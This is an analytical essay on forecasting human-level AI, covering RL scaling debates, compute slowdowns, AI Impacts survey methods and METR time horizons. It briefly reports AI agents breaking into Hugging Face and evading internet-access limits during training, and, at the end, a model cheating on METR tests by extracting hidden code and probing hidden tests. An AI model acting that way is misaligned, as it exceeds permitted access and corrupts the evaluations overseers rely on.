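### Ord's case for slowing from 2027

The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow even if all these inputs keep growing for a while, because the newer ways of using computation yield smaller gains. In *How well does RL scale?* (2025), he argued that the growth of pre-training, the initial training on text, had already stalled and that reinforcement learning was a poor replacement.

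He based this largely on a chart that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. The chart shows scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. When o1 used 100 times as much computation while answering, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%, or about half as many points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, OpenAI would need about 10,000 times (100²) as much computation for reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much computation while answering.

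Ord concluded that reinforcement learning helps mainly by training models to make good use of longer reasoning, so users get the benefit only if the model reasons for longer. A company can spread the one-time cost of training over all its customers, but someone has to pay for the longer reasoning each time the model is used.

Toby Ord gave a date for the slowdown when he answered readers' questions in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*. He thought developers could increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much computation as pre-training, and about tenfold again after that. He therefore expected only "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+", so rapid progress in 2026 is very weak evidence against him. He also thought test scores had become less representative, because reinforcement learning mostly improves the skills that developers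 can check and choose to train.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the extra cost doesn't last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell by about two thirds in eight months. The paper estimates that costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that cost $50,000 when a model first managed it would cost $500 two years later.

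The reply also questions the factor of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axis, and the comparison relies on very few points. In one study of smaller training runs, a better algorithm more than doubled the gain from each increase in reinforcement learning.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes that costs are out of control. Its *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a model will use more computation on a larger task even if it is no less efficient. Redwood estimates that leading models do tasks at the limit of their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have got longer.

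These replies are convincing about cost, but they do less to answer Ord's other worry, that further training will produce fewer new abilities. Falling costs don't help with tasks that no model can do yet. His prediction of some slowing is reasonable, but a few points on one company's chart are weak evidence that it will happen in 2027.

### How much a slowdown would delay

Whitfill and his co-authors have estimated what slower growth in computing power would do to dates. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, and these also take computing power. Time horizons and OpenAI's computing power both grew at steady exponential rates up to 2025, so in the model the two growth rates are proportional:

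future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

If computing power grows half as fast, time horizons will also grow half as fast. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this claim on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute in nearly a straight line, although it levelled off somewhat at the highest amounts of compute.

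One projection uses OpenAI's spending plans, as the press reported them in September 2025. Under those plans, computing power would grow at about its usual rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend suggests. It would reach an 80% success rate seven years later than the trend suggests.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress they require comes after it begins. Suppose time horizons double every seven months until 2028 and every fourteen months after that. A milestone three doublings away in 2028 would take three and a half years instead of one and three quarters. A milestone six doublings away would take seven years instead of three and a half, which is twice the delay. If the levelling off is real, the delays are even longer, and even week-long tasks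 are delayed by seven years instead of two.

The model leaves out the possibility that AI researchers could find better algorithms without more computing power, which would make the delays much shorter. Including human researchers hardly changed the result. When Whitfill and colleagues did so, halving the growth of computing power reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. METR, which employs one of the three, had expected a milder effect. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicted that limits on computing power would slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", with extra investment in algorithms making up part of the loss.

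The forecast also assumes that time horizons had been doubling every seven months. They have grown faster since then, so AI may pass more milestones before any slowdown begins. The figures are most useful for illustrating how a gradual slowdown, with no disaster or ban, could delay some milestones by most of a decade.

### Choosing to slow down

AI companies deliberately slowed some of their work in 2026, mostly after their own systems behaved dangerously. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused some of the reinforcement learning of its newest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for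 several weeks.

OpenAI announced a wider pause in September on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It had found that an agent in training had got round the limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported.

Pauses as short as two weeks delay progress but don't stall it. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles about every five months, so a two-week pause delays growth by about a tenth of a doubling. This may overstate the loss, because researchers can keep working during the pause and rival companies don't stop.

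In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

The US government has refused to impose a slowdown. President Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. A few days later he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

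Years earlier, Chalmers had asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the government might try to prevent human-level AI because of the risks. They agreed that it would not, since prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Companies reason similarly about their rivals. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

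Researchers disagree about whether slower progress would be better. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked them what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 38% a faster one, and 27% the current one.

A deliberate stall would probably require the United States and China to agree on limits and check each other's compliance. It would help that so few companies make the chips and that large data centres are hard to hide. But the agreement would have to last. Chalmers thought governments might use legal, financial or military means to prevent human-level AI, but doubted that they could do so indefinitely. As algorithms improved, breaking the agreement would also take less computing power, so the limits would have to get stricter every year.

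### What the survey dates assume

Most published survey dates leave these dangers out. AI Impacts told respondents to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" when estimating when HLMI would arrive. Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey used the same condition. A respondent who thinks a nuclear war is likely can therefore still give an early date, because the question covers only futures in which science continues.

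The condition is also vague. A nuclear war would surely count as a disruption of "scientific activity" and a two-week pause at one company surely wouldn't, but respondents might disagree about whether a worldwide ban on large training runs or a collapse in investment would. AI Impacts' published wording for full automation of labour (FAOL) doesn't include the condition, so the dates for FAOL and HLMI may rest on slightly different assumptions.

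To get an unconditional forecast, one has to add the chance of disruption back in. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by the start of 2042, provided nothing disrupts progress. She also thinks there is a 1% chance each year of a disruption that ends progress for good, and that this risk has nothing to do with how close HLMI is. Then:

- the chance of fifteen years without such a disruption is 0.99^15 ≈ 86%
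- 50% × 86% = 43%

Her unconditional chance is at least 43%. It is probably higher, because a disruption in 2040 makes no difference if HLMI arrived in 2032. If she thinks arrival is equally likely in each of the fifteen years, her unconditional chance is about 46%.

An annual risk of 5% would matter much more. Progress would have only a 46% chance of lasting the full fifteen years, and the lower bound would fall to 23%. But if the 1% risk were of a disruption that delayed progress by three years instead of ending it, her chance for 2042 would still be about 49%.

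## What surveys of AI researchers say, and how their dates are made

Since the early 1970s, people have been asking AI researchers when machines will match or surpass human intelligence, and the median answer has always been between 18 and 50 years away. The surveys differ in who was asked and what kind of machine they were asked about. In the largest surveys, the published date is calculated from the responses and may not be one that any respondent gave. A different but equally reasonable calculation can move it by decades.

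### Surveys from 1972 to 2024

The British AI researcher Donald Michie ran the earliest of these surveys in 1972 and described it in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). He asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at adult human level. Their median answer was fifty years.

The next few surveys were mostly of people at conferences. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How Long Until Human-Level AI?*, questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 meeting for researchers who wanted to build general intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) collected 35 replies at a conference in Oxford for their *Machine Intelligence Survey*. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom polled members of the Greek AI association, the hundred most cited AI authors and people at further conferences, and received 170 replies.

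In 2016, AI Impacts ran a broader survey, writing to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from 2019. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022 and expanded it to six conferences and journals in 2023.

AI Impacts collected answers for its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports that the organisers sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies. They analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people they had invited by mistake.

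| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | What had to arrive | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Unknown | Intelligence at adult human level | 2022 |
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | Unknown | A machine that passes the Turing test | 2040 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence | 41% | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
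| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | 31% | A machine that does most human professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 published researchers | 21% | HLMI | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 published researchers | About 17% | Machines that beat the median paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 published researchers | 17% | HLMI | 2059 or 2060 |
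| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 published researchers | 15% | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 published researchers | 10% | HLMI | 2042 |

The 2022 round has two dates because a later paper gives 2060 for the answers that AI Impacts had first reported as 2059.

Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that has to do much less than HLMI, which may help explain why their date of 2040 is earlier than those from the 2016 to 2022 surveys. Their machine could be no better than an ordinary employee and fail completely at some professions, while HLMI has to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In *AI Impacts Survey* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls this "a very high bar" and stresses that it covers physical tasks as well as intellectual ones. People easily mix up the two definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, for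 example, pairs AI Impacts' 2023 date with Müller and Bostrom's wording.

The AI Impacts rounds are easier to compare, because the questions have stayed almost the same. Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date hardly moved, so the wait shrank mostly because six years had passed. The date then moved about 13 years earlier in a single round and another five in the next. The wait, measured from each survey, went from 45 years to 37, then 24, then 18.

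ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and they seem a more likely cause of the sudden change in 2023 than the four added conferences and journals. Some of the change could still have come from those additions, whose authors may have had different views. Respondents gave the 2024 answers before the coding agents of 2025 and 2026, so the 2042 date is a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

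### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts doesn't ask anyone for a single date. In 2023 it gave some respondents the definition of HLMI and others the definition of full automation of labour (FAOL), and each person answered three questions about timing. Someone might say that HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. The analysts then did three things:

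1. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, showing the chance of arrival by any future year.
2. They averaged everyone's curves, year by year.
3. They found the year in which the average reached 50%.

For the first step, they used a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves with two adjustable numbers. One number mainly controls the shape of the curve and the other stretches it over a longer or shorter period. The computer chooses both to minimise the total squared error:

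(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Here p is a chance the person gave, t is the number of years that goes with it, and F(t) is the height of the curve at t. A gamma curve can fit the answers of the person above very closely, giving about 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 88% at 50.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always match a respondent's three answers, and some of the fits are bad. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis that AI Impacts published on its own website, describes a respondent who gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years. The curve fitted to that person's answers gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in several thousand. A gamma curve also always climbs towards 100%, so it can't represent the view that there is a 30% chance HLMI will never arrive.

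These errors hardly affect the combined result. Most of the original gamma curves fit acceptably, and the aggregate barely changed when Adamczewski replaced them with more flexible curves that pass through all three answers exactly.

The second step matters much more. Suppose three people give the following chances that HLMI will arrive by certain years (the numbers are invented).

| By | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average | Median |
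|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 70% | 10% | 1% | 27% | 10% |
| 2045 | 90% | 30% | 3% | 41% | 30% |
| 2060 | 98% | 60% | 7% | 55% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 95% | 25% | 73% | 95% |

Both methods reach 50% in about 2055, but they differ widely in the years before and after. The average gives a 27% chance of HLMI by 2035, almost entirely because of Ana, and a 27% chance that it won't have arrived by 2100, mostly because of Carla. The median follows Ben and puts much more of the probability in the middle of the century. Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real data for HLMI, FAOL and each of four occupations. In each case, the median started below the average and later overtook it.

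Averaging the years instead of the probabilities doesn't work, because a wait can't be shorter than zero but has no upper limit. When AI Impacts asked how many years it would take for FAOL to become 50% likely, the median answer was 70 years and the average was about 784,000. A few people had evidently entered enormous numbers, perhaps because they thought FAOL would never happen.

Some statisticians prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, because an ordinary average barely reflects differences between very small chances. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of the odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. But a single answer of 0% brings the geometric mean down to zero, and many respondents gave 0% or 100%. Adamczewski could use the method only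 after moving the extreme answers away from 0% and 100%. He found that the ordinary average gives roughly the same result as treating every answer below 10% as 10% and every answer above 90% as 90%. He thinks this discards too much, since some respondents had been asked when the chance would be 10% or 90%.

### Asking for a year or for a chance

Half of the respondents gave the year in which the chance of arrival would reach a set level (fixed probabilities), and the other half gave the chance of arrival within a set number of years (fixed years). A person with a settled opinion should give answers that lie on the same curve either way. Adamczewski's tables of the raw 2023 data for HLMI show that the two halves gave quite different answers.

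| Question | Median answer | Middle 70% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 years | 2 to 20 years |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 years | 7 to 50 years |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 years | 15 to 100 years |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% to 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 4% to 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | 10% to 95% |

AI Impacts asked some researchers for the year when the chance would reach 50%, and their median answer was twenty years away, in 2043. It asked others for the chance within a given number of years. Their median answer was 30% for twenty years and reached 50% only at forty years, in 2063. AI Impacts combined the two groups to get its published date of 2047, which is fairly close to the first group's median. If it had asked everyone for a chance, the average of the answers would have passed 50% in the late 2050s.

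The same thing happens with single occupations. When asked how likely it was that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median respondent said 50%. Among those asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. Throughout AI Impacts' surveys, questions about fixed years have consistently produced later dates than questions that ask for a year.

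The two groups may answer differently because people asked for a year pick one that seems sensible, while people asked how likely an unprecedented event is start from a low number. The years in the question may also influence the answers, since someone asked about 10, 20 and 40 years could assume that these cover the reasonable range. Neither explanation shows which group's answers are more accurate.

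The effect also complicates comparisons with older surveys. Sandberg and Bostrom asked only for years, as did Müller and Bostrom. If they had asked half of their respondents for chances instead, their dates would probably have been later.

### Tasks or occupations

The wording of the event makes an even larger difference. Portfolio reports that the median date in the 2024 round was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL. The gap has appeared in every AI Impacts round.

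| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

FAOL should come at about the same time as HLMI, since occupations consist of tasks. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts divided the respondents at random, and groups of this size should have had very similar opinions, so the wording or order of the questions must account for nearly all of the gap.

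AI Impacts suggests that some people may misread full automation of labor (FAOL) as requiring employers to adopt the machines. That would explain the late dates, because people can keep doing a job for decades after a machine could do it.

The two questions also differ in what comes before them. Grace and colleagues point out that respondents in the FAOL group first give dates for several specific occupations. After thinking about everything a surgeon does, a respondent may look for the hardest job she can imagine. Respondents in the HLMI group go straight to "every task", which is easier to imagine as a long list of small tasks, each of which a machine might soon do.

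Only the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) assume no disruption. This should make the forecasts for full automation of labor (FAOL) somewhat later, but a respondent would have to expect a very high risk of disruption for it to explain a 56-year gap.

The answers for FAOL are also unusually divided. Adamczewski plotted the probability of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 on each person's curve, and found one large group near zero and another near 100%. The answers for HLMI also varied widely, but did not form two such groups. This roughly fits the idea that some people read FAOL as feasibility and others as adoption, although people who all understood the question correctly could also disagree that sharply.

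HLMI is the better guide to when researchers expect capable machines if the misreading explains most of the gap, but FAOL is better if people give early dates for HLMI because they forget how varied human work is. AI Impacts could find out which explanation is right by asking respondents to explain their answers, or by asking the same person both questions and pointing out any conflict.

### Adamczewski's combined date

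Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two descriptions of the same event and merges them, giving the two questions equal weight. He fits a curve exactly to each person's answers and takes the median of the curves instead of the average. This gives a 20% chance of the event by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 2023 answers can therefore support a wide range of dates, depending on how they are analyzed.

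| Question | How the answers are combined | Year of a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, asked for a year | Median answer | 2043 |
| HLMI, asked for a chance | Median answer | 2063 |
| HLMI, both ways of asking | Average of curves, as published | 2047 |
| FAOL, asked for a year | Median answer | 2093 |
| FAOL, both ways of asking | Average of curves, as published | 2116 |
| HLMI and FAOL together | Median of curves | 2073 |

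The group asked how likely full automation of labor (FAOL) was within set periods gave a median answer of only 10% for the longest period, fifty years, so we can't derive a year for FAOL from its answers.

Part of the case for merging is how people use the results. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL; six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Most readers of those seven articles would have learned that researchers expect machines to outdo people by 2047, but not that an almost equivalent question produced a date 69 years later.

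But the merged date of 2073 doesn't correct the 2047 date. Merging contradictory answers doesn't show which is right if the two questions describe the same event, and if people understood them as different events, the result estimates the date of neither. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that merging the questions is an improvement, and "very low" confidence that taking the median of the curves is better than averaging them. He chose the median mainly for convenience, because it gives the same result whether one combines the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability.

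He is much more confident that charts and summaries should show how far individuals disagree. In his merged results, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance of automation by 2048, while another quarter gave more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half of answers ranged from 25% to 100%. Two respondents picked at random could easily include one who expected automation within a few decades and another who thought it practically impossible this century, but a single median makes the group appear to agree.

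Earlier charts may have hidden some of this. The band around their average curve showed how precisely the survey had measured the average, and it was narrow because there were thousands of respondents. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would have covered almost the whole chart.

Adamczewski accepts that one could call expert opinion "undefined or unstable", because the spread comes partly from the wording of the questions. He still thinks combined figures are useful, and recommends giving two points instead of one, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This avoids treating the median year as a prediction, but the wording remains a problem because both points depend on the decision to merge the questions.

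### Who replies

Nine out of ten people invited in 2024 didn't reply, and those who did may not be typical. A moderate link between people's opinions and their willingness to answer could change the result considerably. For example, if half of the respondents expect HLMI by 2047, and people who expect it by then are twice as likely to reply as people who don't, then only a third of those invited expect it by then.

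AI Impacts tried to prevent non-response bias in its 2023 survey by saying little about the survey's contents in its invitations and by offering respondents $50. It also compared the people who replied with those who didn't, and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but the comparison covered only traits that the organisers could look up, such as workplace and citation count. They couldn't check whether non-respondents had different views about AI, which matters most.

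Estimates can also differ greatly between groups of researchers. In the 2016 round, researchers from Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those from North America gave it the same chance within 74 years. Müller and Bostrom's groups differed less, with a median of 2040 among people at the AGI conferences and 2050 among the most cited researchers. When groups differ as much as they did in 2016, a survey that reached a different mix of people could get quite a different date.

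When AI Impacts presented the 2023 results in a discussion titled *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one commenter worried that selection bias made the survey a poor use of money. Another replied that the critic hadn't estimated the size of the bias, and that even a serious bias would do less harm to comparisons between questions, such as which tasks people expect machines to master first. Comparisons between survey rounds are also less affected if the bias stays about the same, but it may have changed, since the response rate has halved since 2016.

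Even if everyone invited to a survey responded, the choice of whom to invite could bias the results. People who think AI has a great future are more likely to make a career of it, so a survey of AI researchers may overrepresent optimists. A linguist or neuroscientist who thinks the whole approach is mistaken will rarely publish at a machine-learning conference.

On the other hand, the survey probably has too few people from the leading AI companies. Portfolio reports that these companies publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. Their researchers see new models months before outsiders do, and may also expect earlier dates. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found the academics more sceptical about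 explosive growth than the people from frontier companies. The sample is small, and explosive growth isn't the same as HLMI, but the finding suggests that leaving out company researchers makes the survey's dates later.

If company researchers expect HLMI sooner and have been dropping out of the sample, the survey's dates should have moved later. Instead, they have moved almost twenty years earlier since 2016, so this change in the sample can't explain the shift and may have hidden some of it. People who work for these companies could also be too optimistic, since their careers and often the value of their shares depend on rapid progress, so including more of them wouldn't necessarily make the forecast more accurate.

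Critics have also objected to AI Impacts' funders. Open Philanthropy, which paid for Carlsmith's and Cotra's work on computing power, has also supported AI Impacts. It has long been concerned about the dangers of advanced AI, so it might prefer results that make such AI look close. The best protection against this is that other people can check the work. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost unchanged since 2016, and Adamczewski's code and the data behind it are public. AI Impacts itself published his combined date, which is 26 years later than AI Impacts' best-known date. Zhang and colleagues' date of 2060 is also close to the dates from the AI Impacts surveys before and after theirs, though their team has received money from Open Philanthropy as well.

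### Whether researchers can forecast

Knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make someone good at predicting when much better ones will exist. A researcher can spend years improving image recognition without needing to think about how many surgeons there will be in 2060. In the online discussion of the 2023 survey, a commenter defended calling the respondents experts but noted that, according to the paper, very few of them had thought at length about AI's long-term effects.

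The effects of wording support this criticism. If a researcher had already worked out when she expected HLMI, her answer shouldn't depend much on whether a questionnaire asked for a year or a probability. Differences of twenty years or more between the two wordings suggest that many respondents were forming an opinion as they answered.

AI Impacts researchers wrote that experts' predictions shouldn't be taken as "a reliable guide to objective truth" but could be one important piece of evidence, as Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* (2024) reports. This is reasonable, because people who work with these systems know things about them that outsiders don't. How much weight their predictions should get depends on how well the same kind of people have predicted AI before. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated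 it*, finds that over the last eighteen months AI experts mostly expected slower progress than occurred. Some forecasting panels now include superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy but usually know less about AI.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) defends the survey more strongly when it replies to criticisms of the questions about human extinction. The 2023 survey asked about this risk in four slightly different ways, and the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. AI Impacts takes this agreement as a sign that the finding is robust. By that standard, the dates for HLMI and FAOL are not robust.

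The shift in the dates is more trustworthy than the dates themselves. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier, and both moved earlier again in 2024. However people interpret the two questions, this is good evidence that recent progress surprised researchers. It is weaker evidence that the new dates are right, since people who have just been surprised can overcorrect.

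### A poll from October 2026

The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers much simpler questions between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks for which nobody trained it. The respondents had all published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, some of them only preprints, which haven't been through peer review. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the poll, gives these answers on timing:

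| When AGI arrives | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| It already exists | 22.3% |
| Within two years | 24.3% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% |
| Never | 3.9% |

The remaining 30% presumably chose a later date or gave none. The middle respondent therefore expects AGI between about 2029 and 2031, more than a decade before the latest HLMI date.

Much of that difference probably comes from the definitions. A system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks very well, but can't lay bricks and costs more than the people it matches, would be AGI by Cybernews's definition and still fall far short of HLMI. The researchers in this poll had also seen nearly two more years of progress than those who answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024.

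The poll is too small to support precise conclusions. The 22.3% who think AGI exists are 23 people. Even if Cybernews had chosen its respondents at random from all AI researchers, the true share could easily be anywhere from 14% to 30%. An online poll by a news site may also attract people with strong opinions. The results show how many people chose each answer, not how likely they thought it was. Someone who chose "within two years" might have been almost certain or have thought it only slightly more likely than the other options.

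The researchers were less confident about how AGI would come about. Slightly over half, 52.4%, said that it would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought present methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. Two thirds said that AGI exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 19 of the 103 must have said both this and that AGI would need a breakthrough. Some of them may expect the breakthrough soon, or believe that it has already happened.

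## Current forecasts from trends, panels and laboratory leaders

AI Impacts surveys researchers every year or two, and most of them give a quick answer. Other forecasters revise their dates every few months and explain why. Some extrapolate from measured trends, some sit on standing panels, and some run the companies that build AI systems. Their latest dates for something like human-level AI range from 2027 to 2050.

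### How METR measures a time horizon

Most trend forecasts start from a graph that METR first published in March 2025. It shows how quickly the time horizons of the leading AI systems have grown.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates the time a task takes a person. METR pays people skilled in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

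An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is how long the task takes a person. The fitting program chooses h and k to match the agent's results as closely as it can. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, k, controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an invented agent with a 12-hour horizon and k = 1, the curve gives:

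| How long the task takes a person | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour 20 minutes | 90% |
| 3 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 20% |

A 12-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time, on average, at tasks that take people about 12 hours. The agent is usually several times faster than people at tasks it can do. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR counts only work that nobody could easily split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks.

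The human times are how long the tasks take people who are new to the project, such as a freelancer on the first day. An employee who knows the code could finish many of them much sooner.

### From half a day to a month

In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024. Using a larger set of tasks released in January, METR (2026) estimated doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

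A forecaster has to choose one of these rates. Suppose she wants to know when AI will complete software tasks that take a person a full working month, or 167 hours, half the time. She can start from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and which had a horizon of about 12 hours:

- 167 ÷ 12 ≈ 13.9
- log₂ 13.9 ≈ 3.8 doublings

| Doubling time | Period it comes from | Time for 3.8 doublings | Date |
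|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 338 days | January 2027 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 498 days | June 2027 |
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 745 days | February 2028 |

The starting point is uncertain too. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even at the slowest of the three rates, that interval puts the month-long task anywhere from October 2026 to October 2028.

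METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

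This gives a rough check on the table. OpenAI began releasing Astra seven months after Opus 4.6 came out. By then the horizon would have reached about 62 hours at the 89-day rate, 37 hours at the 131-day rate, and 25 hours at the 196-day rate. A working week is about 40 hours, so the middle rate came closest. Reaching 167 hours would take another 2.1 doublings, or until around April 2027 at 3.6 months each. But METR measured the two models on different sets of tasks, which could account for part of the change.

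### Objections to the trend

METR agrees with many of the objections to its graph. It has marked measurements above 16 hours on its earlier task suite as unreliable, because the suite had too few tasks that long. Cotra adds that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses, because paying several professionals to spend a week on the same problem is expensive.

The fitted curve also assumes that doubling the length of a task always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In the new fit, tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take thirty. Outside that range, difficulty rose with length much as METR assumes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending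 it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models made the easier step between 2023 and early 2025, so a trend that includes those years may make later progress look easier than it is. This is a reason to distrust the exact doubling times, but it gives little reason to expect horizons to stop growing.

An employer would rarely accept a worker who fails half the time, and horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of only 3 hours 6 minutes. METR has found very similar growth at both levels, so requiring 80% success mostly adds a delay. For a fivefold gap, or about 2.4 doublings, the delay is seven months if horizons double every 89 days and fifteen months if they double every 196 days. Nobody has a good measurement for work that needs 99% reliability, because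 METR would need a large number of very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a hidden test. When a model cheats, its measured horizon depends heavily on which cheating attempts METR detects and whether METR counts them as failures.

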